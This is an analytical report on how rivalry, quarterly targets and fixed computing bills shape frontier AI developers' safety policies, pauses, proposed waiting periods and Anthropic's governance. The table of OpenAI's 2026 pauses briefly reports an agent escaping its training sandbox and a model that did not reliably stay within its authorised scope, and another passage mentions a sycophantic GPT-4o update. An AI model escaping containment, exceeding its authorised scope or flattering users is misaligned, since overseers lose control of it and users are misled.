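A developer may weaken a safety commitment because a rival is gaining on it, because it wants more revenue, because it has learned that a risk is smaller than it feared, or because it promised something it can't deliver. An outsider who blames competition needs a statement from the developer that rivals were the reason, a change that closely follows a rival's move, or internal documents in which managers discuss competition.

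Timing alone is weak evidence that a rival caused a developer to change its safety policy, because frontier developers release models so often that almost any change comes soon after a rival's launch. A company's own statement is better evidence, though companies look better blaming competition than admitting they wanted more revenue. Internal documents would be the best evidence, but they tend to come out in lawsuits, and California sued OpenAI only in November 2026.

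### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, let the company release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version let it release more dangerous models if their safeguards were strong enough. Under that version, OpenAI also "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's.

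OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards prevent less harm once a rival offers the same dangerous help. That makes sense for misuse, because refusing to help criminals won't stop them if they can already get what they need from a rival's unguarded model.

A rival's carelessness doesn't justify relaxing precautions against accidents that begin inside a developer's own company. It would not have made the attack on Hugging Face less harmful. Suppose a careless developer has a 4% yearly chance of a serious accident and a careful one has a 1% chance, so the chance of at least one accident is about 5%. If the careful developer relaxes until its own chance is 3%, it is still safer than its rival, but the combined chance rises to almost 7%.

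The clause explicitly refers to OpenAI's rivals, which is strong evidence that competition shaped the policy, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard. The same framework also made the company more cautious in August 2026, when OpenAI thought Astra might reach the "Critical" level, at which the framework requires safeguards during development.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had qualified their commitments in similar ways before OpenAI did. In a footnote added to its policy in October 2024, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind made its adoption of the measures partly dependent on whether others adopted similar ones.

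### Reports of shorter safety tests

Four days before OpenAI published its new framework, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that the company had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

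Some evidence supports the sources' explanation. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The chief executive publicly acknowledged that a competitor had made him hurry, although he was talking about launch dates, not testing.

The evidence that pressure from rivals shortened the tests is therefore moderately good, but it rests on anonymous accounts. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, since a computer can run in a day what once took people weeks. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew later that month doesn't show whether the tests got worse, because more time with the same tests would probably not have caught the sycophancy.

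### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is the clearest case. When it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said the policy required it to pause training more powerful models "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

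Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its new policy that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also gave reasons less related to competition: it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less willing to regulate, and no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements by itself.

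This is strong evidence, because the company named its rivals as a reason and made their position part of the condition. The timing adds little, because the policy changed three days before the government announced it would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and someone looking only at the dates could just as easily blame the Pentagon.

Gan's model of three racing developers casts some doubt on Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In the model, a developer that holds back alone still lowers the risk, though by much less than a shared rule would. But the model leaves out any influence a leading company has on laws and other developers' practices, which is a large part of what Anthropic fears losing.

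Anthropic also held back a model despite its weaker pledge. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If so, the delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its written promise to pause. A company's policy and its behaviour can change in opposite directions, so neither is a reliable guide to the other.

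thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is easier to change than one in the SB 53 framework.

### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 while its rivals carried on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) gives two reasons for the summer pauses: the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes most of what OpenAI stopped, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* covers the earlier halt to some work on Astra. The table adds the September pause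 and the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet-capable tools | The July attack on Hugging Face | Until staff had assessed each workload |
| Astra work that fell short of new security rules (from 7 August) | Evidence that Astra might be "Critical" | Until staff had upgraded each environment |
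| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Both of the above | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both of the above | No end date at the time |
| Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent's escape from its training sandbox | No end date at the time |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Indefinite |

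Together these pauses affected much of OpenAI's research on new models, but they didn't stop the company from selling products. It began rolling out Astra less than three weeks after announcing the August pause. By the end of November it had also released GPT-6.2, a newer model than the one it had shelved.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure, and an outsider would need OpenAI's original training schedule to calculate one. Part of the August cost comes from the new monitoring, which Help Net Security reports adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

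The time lost to a pause may matter more. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A two-week pause would use up about 15% of a three-month lead if rivals kept working.

Some of the cost may have come back as revenue. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with such a shortage can earn money from chips that would otherwise have been training a model, if it can switch them to serving customers.

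The pauses show that a developer can stop important work with strong rivals close behind. They are weaker evidence that developers act before something goes wrong, because the largest pauses followed an attack or an escape. An incident raises the company's estimate of the risk, and a second failure would look much worse while regulators were already asking about the first. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public release. The limits on Astra in August also came partly from tests.

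Rivals didn't slow down when OpenAI did. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with an acceleration at Meta, and Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relays a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for a slower pace.

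Altman seems to have anticipated the problem. When he announced the August pause, he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports. Three weeks later, according to Siddiqui, he told staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui noted that agreement could be difficult.

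### Amodei's waiting period

Both companies now want rules that bind everyone. A private agreement would be quicker than a law, but competitors that agree to slow their products down may violate competition law. In September Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He still wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislators worked on laws, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

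Amodei's most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. He wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The wait would give people time to study the new model before it influenced its successor.

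The wait has little effect on a slow developer but a large one on a very fast developer. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if it needed each generation to help build the next and did nothing else during the wait.

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
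| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait reduces the pace of the slowest developer in the table by a third and that of the fastest by 90%. Real companies would slow down less, because they could carry on with older models in the meantime. They could also try to make each generation a bigger improvement, which would defeat some of the purpose of the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, though Amodei may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The table suggests why a company would hesitate to go further alone. If models took 10 days to build and one developer waited 60 days each time, a rival that didn't wait could build seven models for every one the developer built. With a 14-day wait, the rival would build 2.4. The difference between the 14 days Anthropic accepts by itself and the 60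 to 90 it wants for everyone roughly indicates how much competition holds it back, though some of the difference may reflect caution about an untested rule.

A voluntary wait is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the wait. A researcher who studies why a model makes mistakes could be making the next model safer, more capable, or both.

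### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November, the same day Amodei published his plan. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and each developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing one. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing. OpenAI argued that without shared standards, more careful companies would be at a disadvantage.

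To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words (or word fragments) that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the probabilities multiply to 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

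Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, provided that everyone uses the same text, none of the models was trained on it, and the scores account for differences in how models split words. But it measures the effects of pretraining better than those of later training. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused in August, can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. A rule based on perplexity alone could therefore fail to detect the kind of progress that had worried the company most.

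*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei also wants capability thresholds, and he too leaves the numbers to a government agency.

### Who would gain from common rules

Critics suspect that leading AI developers want to hold back their competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that regulating developers with "armies of lawyers" lets them write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complained that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but didn't address how to control the officials who would regulate it.

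The first complaint has some merit because fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit is a trivial expense for Anthropic, but it would use up a quarter of a start-up's $20 million budget. A common waiting period could also keep companies in their current order, since a company six months behind would still be six months behind afterward.

The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier developers. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) took a similar position. It suggested an agreed yearly limit on the growth of AI capability but would have exempted less powerful models from licences and audits. Such an exemption would protect a company like Argil as long as it didn't train frontier models. It would help a serious challenger less, because the rules would start to apply just as it began to threaten the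 leaders.

A capability threshold could help followers, because the leader reaches it first and has to stop there while the others catch up. The companies asking for rules also don't lead on every measure. Google says its Gemini 4 model, released on 18 November, ranks first on an index of coding agents. A developer that is losing ground has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down, so these companies may be acting out of self-interest even if they aren't protecting a lead.

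Chinese officials worry that American calls for a slower pace are a coordinated attempt to keep China from catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). Amodei gives them some reason to worry, because he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He argues that American developers can slow down only if they keep their lead, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, two to four delays of 90 days would use up a lead of that size. But they might slow down too if part of their progress comes from copying American models.

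Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi supports much of what Amodei wants but doubts that mandatory tests and risk reports would change much unless regulators could act on them, and thinks a determined company could game a risk report.

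It is hard to tell whom the rules would favour until somebody specifies the thresholds. A limit just above the best current model would stop the leading developer first, while a far higher one would not affect any developer for years.

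## Quarterly targets and fixed bills

A developer may refuse to delay a release even when no rival is close behind. Its managers may have a quarterly profit target to meet, or a computing bill that stays the same whether or not they release anything.

Short-termism means giving up a project worth more than it costs to improve a near-term figure. Suppose a security upgrade costs $100 million now and prevents future losses with a present value of $300 million. A manager who cancels it raises this quarter's profit by $100 million but leaves the company $200 million poorer. American accounting rules make research especially tempting to cut, because companies have to count its full cost straight away, whereas they can spread the cost of a building over many years.

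Neglecting safety isn't always short-termism. When outsiders would suffer most of the harm, even a very patient manager may profit from skipping a precaution.

### Why managers do it when nobody is fooled

The economist Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that managers may sacrifice long-term value even when investors fully expect it. The managers in his model care about today's share price as well as the company's long-run value. They can raise this year's profit, but doing so reduces later profits by a larger amount. Investors can't see them do it, but use this year's profit to predict future profits.

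Here is a simplified version with invented figures. A manager who pulls forward x billion dollars of profit destroys x²/2 billion dollars of long-run value. Every dollar of unexpected profit adds $4 to the company's market value, because investors think some of it will recur. The manager gives market value a weight of 20% and long-run value a weight of 80%, and so maximises

0.2 × 4 × (x − e) − 0.8 × x²/2

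e is the amount that investors expect the manager to pull forward. The best choice is x = 1, whatever e is. Investors work this out and subtract $1 billion from the profit they see. The share price gets no boost, and the company has lost $0.5 billion of value.

If the manager stopped, the company would save that $0.5 billion. But investors would still subtract $1 billion, conclude that business was bad, and cut the market value by $4 billion. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone would be better off if the manager didn't cheat and investors didn't expect cheating.

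The damage depends on how much investors read into one year's profit. If an unexpected dollar of profit added only $1 to the company's market value, the manager would pull forward $0.25 billion and destroy about $0.03 billion. The damage would also be smaller if investors could see what the manager had cut, but AI developers disclose very little about their safety spending.

### What happens around profit forecasts

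Finance executives admit to this behaviour. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 of them for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), asking what their companies might do if they looked likely to miss a profit target. Eighty percent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said they would delay a new project, even if it meant losing a little value. Separately, 78% said they would give up some value to keep profits smooth. Executives had little reason to exaggerate such unflattering behaviour, though the survey can't show how much value they gave up.

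In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Stephen Terry (2023) compared American companies whose profits just met stock analysts' forecasts with companies that just missed. Research spending grew two to three percentage points more slowly at the companies that just met forecasts, and they later innovated less. Executives whose companies just missed earned less, which gives executives a personal reason to cut research. Terry estimates that the pressure to meet forecasts slows economic growth by at most a tenth of a percentage point a year. In his model, the pressure also benefits shareholders by stopping managers from spending too much on projects they like.

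The closest evidence to AI safety comes from workplace injuries. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, 2017) combined injury records from American workplaces with the employers' financial results. About one worker in 27 was injured or fell ill through work each year at companies that missed profit forecasts or beat them comfortably. At companies that just met or narrowly beat forecasts, the rate was roughly 12% higher, at about one in 24. These companies had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending.

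The link was stronger where an employer's insurance premiums depended less on its own injury claims. Companies that would soon have had to pay for injuries seem to have taken fewer risks. Insurers can't yet base a frontier AI developer's premiums on its own claims.

These patterns are suggestive but not conclusive, because managers can influence whether their company meets a forecast. If luck alone decided, companies just above and just below the forecast should be very similar. Suppose 100 companies are about to miss narrowly and another 100 are about to succeed narrowly. Half of the first group cut research by 10% and reach the target. The 150 companies now just above the line have an average cut of 3.3%, and the 50 below it have no cut. The gap is 3.3%, though no company cut by that amount. If the 50 that cut have managers who skimp on research every quarter anyway, some of the gap would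 exist without a target.

A rush of orders could also raise both profits and injuries. Caskey and Ozel's comparison with companies that beat forecasts comfortably makes this explanation less likely, because a rush should have put many companies in that group. A company that cuts research in March may only be postponing the work until April.

### Do companies change when they list?

In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw because the market has fallen, so he used movements in the Nasdaq index just after filing as a chance influence on which companies went public. Going public didn't change how many patents companies produced, but their patents received about 40% fewer citations. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential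 work, although the companies also hired new inventors and bought technology from others.

Earnings pressure may explain only part of this, since inventors may also leave because they can finally sell their shares. An AI developer that lost its best safety researchers would have less capacity for safety work, whatever their reasons for leaving.

John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries (*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, 2015). The private companies invested roughly twice as much relative to their assets and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most to profit news.

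But Naomi Feldman, Laura Kawano and colleagues found the opposite in a later study, *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (2021). American tax returns showed that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research, and that companies shifted their investment towards research after listing. Listing brings in money as well as pressure, and the net effect that researchers find evidently depends on which companies they compare.

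### The case that investors are patient

Steven Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, notes that critics have accused American companies of short-termism for decades. If companies had been sacrificing their future in 1980, their profits should have suffered long ago, yet profits were near record levels when he wrote. Mark Roe (2022), in *Missing the Target*, adds that research spending has grown as a share of the American economy. Investment in buildings and equipment weakened, but it also did so in rich countries where the stock market matters less.

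Anthropic's listing supports them. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, more than 100 times its annualized operating profit for the latest quarter, even on the company's most flattering measure. Investors who paid that much must have been counting on profits beyond next year's.

Kaplan's and Roe's evidence is more reassuring about data centres than about safety. Investors can see a new data centre and work out what it might earn, but they mostly can't tell whether a developer's testers had enough time.

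Investors who tolerate losses may not tolerate slow growth. If investors require a 10% return and expect a company's profits to grow by 9% a year forever, the company is worth 100 times next year's profit, because 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.09) = 100. If they lower their growth forecast to 8%, it is worth only 50 times next year's profit. One disappointing quarter can therefore greatly reduce the value of a company with a very high valuation, if investors take it as a sign of slower growth.

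Prediction market prices implied that Anthropic had lost about 4% of its value when its third-quarter revenue became known, according to thezvi, who thought the fall was small because people already knew about the weak quarter. At a valuation of $1.1 trillion, a 4% loss is $44 billion, more than twice the quarter's revenue. Prediction markets are a rough guide, but these prices suggest that the multiplier in Stein's model could be large for an AI developer.

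### Which figure a delay would hurt

A manufacturer can improve a bad quarter by shipping goods in its last week. An AI developer that charges by use gains less from rushing a release, because a model released a week before the quarter ends adds only a week of revenue to that quarter.

The timing of a release can greatly affect a developer's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Run rate is unaudited and is not the same as revenue earned over a year. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), Anthropic calculates it by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. If a new model brings in an extra $300 million of usage fees in those 28 days, the run rate rises by $3.9 billion. If the developer postponed the release until just after the 28 days, its reported run rate would be $3.9 billion lower,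 even if it recovered the sales a month later.

Anthropic also reports several kinds of profit, which give very different impressions. The table combines figures from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and Arab48's *"أنثروبيك" تسجل إيرادات بنحو 17 مليار دولار وخسائر تتجاوز 23 مليارًا* (2026).

| Measure for the third quarter of 2026 | Result | What it counts |
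|---|---|---|
| Net result | −$23.3 billion | Everything, including a $21.9 billion charge on convertible notes and related instruments |
| Operating result | −$0.57 billion | The cost of running the business, including staff pay in shares and about $2 billion for matching employees' donations |
| Adjusted operating result | +$2.5 billion | The same, without share-based pay and charitable contributions |
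| Cash from operations | About +$2.7 billion | Cash received minus cash paid out in running the business |

The charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, grew with Anthropic's valuation and used no cash. The last row is Arab48's figure of $6.6 billion for nine months minus the $3.93 billion that *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports for the first half.

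Cash is the best guide to whether Anthropic can afford a delay, but investors may watch the adjusted result more closely. That result excludes any pay a safety researcher receives in shares but includes the full cost of the researcher's chips. Doubling safety's share of research computing would cost about $135 million a quarter, based on the earlier estimate of $270 million per half-year. That would have lowered the third quarter's adjusted margin from 15% to about 14%. The margin had already fallen from 19% in the second quarter, so a manager trying to stop a further fall could easily put off the increase in safety computing.

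A delay to pretraining might even improve near-term results. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of its $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers. That computing brought in $16.29 billion of revenue, or almost $7 per dollar spent. At least $5.93 billion of the bill went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve.

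If the developer switched $100 million of chips from training to serving customers, and sold the extra use at the average rate, it would earn nearly $700 million. It would probably earn less in practice, because some chips suit only one kind of work, safety staff also want them, and the most eager customers may already have what they need. Still, earnings pressure mainly discourages delaying a finished model. A manager who cared only about the next quarter might be happy to delay training, since the revenue lost from the new model would come out of later quarters.

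### Bills that stay the same during a delay

Fixed computing contracts put pressure on a company whether or not it is publicly traded. Anthropic was still private when it agreed to $517 billion of computing commitments in the 11 months to August 2026, a figure from The Information cited in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026).

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary because they count different things. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts and finds that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of it, about $441 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters saw an earlier draft of the prospectus that listed at least $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic couldn't cancel or would have to pay for regardless of use. The 10 November version lists $900.9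 billion for purchases and leases of every kind. Anthropic might owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals with no fixed price.

Anthropic's compute commitments are spread over the years to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The bills therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

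At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's bills, which don't include staff pay. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company told investors, as quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, add that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one could hurt revenue noticeably.

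Anthropic owes these bills whether or not it delays a release, so they aren't a cost of waiting. But they increase the profit lost to a delay, C in the break-even rule, because they don't fall when sales do. Suppose a delay costs a developer $1 billion in sales. If its computing bill fell by 80 cents for every dollar of lost sales, the developer would lose only $200 million of profit. If the bill is fixed, the developer loses the whole $1 billion unless it can use the chips profitably elsewhere. For an incident that would cost the developer $60 billion, the delay then has to cut the probability by about 1.7 percentage points to break even, instead of 0.3.

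A developer can keep its computing bill flexible by buying on short terms, but this costs more. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than long-term deals. If the premium were 50%, the same computing under a long contract would have cost about $3.3 billion, or $1.7 billion less. Anthropic bought short-term computing because it was short of chips, not to make pausing easier, and plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity.

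Some of Anthropic's financing also gets more expensive if sales disappoint. The company may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to the chipmaker Broadcom to cover lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, receiving about $49 billion of shares for $42 billion of debt. A delayed release would trigger these penalties if it pushed revenue below the agreed level.

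### How much delay Anthropic can afford

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It expected its share sales to raise another $84.6 billion after fees, at the midpoint of its first price range, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It then sold more shares at a higher price. The two sums come to $231 billion, more than three times the first year's computing bills.

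Six weeks of those bills come to about $8.2 billion, so Anthropic could easily survive a delay like the current one even if it earned nothing during it. A delay of a year or more would be harder to survive because the larger bills that follow would come due. Losing customers permanently would be worse, since the bills continue until 2045.

Amodei said in December 2025 that he plans computing purchases around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of outcomes, so that Anthropic can still pay for them if demand falls short. If the company has kept that financial margin, it could use some of it to cover a voluntary delay, but it would then have less protection if demand also fell short.

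Airlines also have heavy fixed costs, and their record suggests that cash matters for safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Those with lower profits tended to have more accidents afterwards, especially the smaller airlines. Because Rose used earlier profits, it is less likely that the accidents caused the low profits, though bad management might have caused both. If the pattern carries over to AI, the developers to worry about most are those with less cash than Anthropic, because they may be unable to pay their bills without releasing something soon.

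### OpenAI stays private for now

OpenAI postponed its listing partly to avoid earnings pressure. Sam Altman told Fortune in September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public because of the work still needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In the same interview, he said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that weren't obviously good for its business or shareholders (Exame, 2026, *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"*). Later that month, he told a software developers' conference that going public while models' capabilities were changing so much might pressure OpenAI to put investors' expectations ahead of safety (Mint, 2026).

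His explanation fits Stein's model, but safety was probably not the only reason. The New York Times reported in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. One consideration was that SpaceX's shares had dropped sharply after its own listing. In August, Friar told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). So Altman's announcement the next month barely changed the timetable.

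OpenAI could also afford to wait. It had raised $122 billion privately in March, and by the time of the conference it was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors pay for expected growth too, so a weak quarter just before a funding round can be as costly as one just before a public results announcement. But a private company chooses when to raise money and can sometimes wait until a bad quarter has passed.

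OpenAI still faces quarterly targets even though it is private. After falling short of its internal outlook for the fourth quarter, it was pushing for more sales before the end of the year. Anthropic, by contrast, announced its six-week training delay eleven days after going public.

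## Whether ownership and governance can protect a delay

Amodei promised on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed, that the company would take as long as necessary to make its models safe. NPR quoted him as saying, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." Anthropic has the cash to keep that promise for a while. Whether it would keep it in a bad quarter depends on who can insist on a delay and what happens to managers who ignore them.

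Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposed three tests for boards in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026). Sharma asked whether a safety commitment would survive a missed revenue target.

- **Authority to pause.** A company should specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what has to change before work resumes, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't go ahead first and explain later.
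- **Money to sustain the delay.** The board should know what a delay would cost before it approves a launch.
- **Consequences for bypassing the rules.** The responsible board committee should hear about a breach promptly, require a plan to correct it, and penalise unauthorised overrides.

For the money test, Sharma suggests that before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should model a 90-day delay. This exercise should show which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers, and what would happen to cash, forecasts and pay. He chose 90 days as a stress test, not as the right length for every delay.

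Suppose a developer expects revenue of $20 billion next quarter, including $3 billion from a new model, and has $18 billion of costs it can't cut. A 90-day delay turns a $2 billion profit into a $1 billion loss. With $50 billion in the bank, the company can afford that. But if its managers receive bonuses only when revenue reaches $19 billion, they lose their bonuses by agreeing to wait. A board that finds this out before the launch can change the bonus terms while nobody is arguing about a particular model.

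In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They look beyond the number of stops and think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to release, delay, restrict or withhold the model, and a safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee the process. But Sharma explains that under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can proceed.

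A chief executive can therefore order a delay, but it is much less clear who could impose one against the chief executive's wishes.

The policy makes an exception when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must then both approve the risk report. A company under pressure from careless rivals will find that argument tempting, so an extra check makes sense here. But managers don't need the trust's approval if they instead conclude that a model is safe enough.

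Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. This helps them legally justify an expensive delay but doesn't require one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form doesn't make directors accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests.

Anthropic created the trust to fill that gap. According to Anthropic, the trustees own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trust could also demand advance notice of some important board decisions, which gave it time to object but not a veto.

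The trust can now appoint four of seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three seats. However, Sharma notes that one of the trust's four seats has additional approval requirements. If the trust's other three directors wanted a delay and the founders' three opposed it, the director in that seat would decide.

Ordinary shareholders have much less power. thezvi explains that the founders collectively hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on normal matters however many new shares the company issues. A fund that wanted a model released sooner could complain or sell its shares, but it couldn't outvote the founders even if every other public investor agreed with it.

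Anthropic's structure protects a delay well if the founders want it and outside investors don't. If the founders want to release a model, a delay depends on whether the trust's directors are willing to confront them.

### How the founders could dissolve the trust

The founders can also get rid of the trust. NPR reports that this takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block this.

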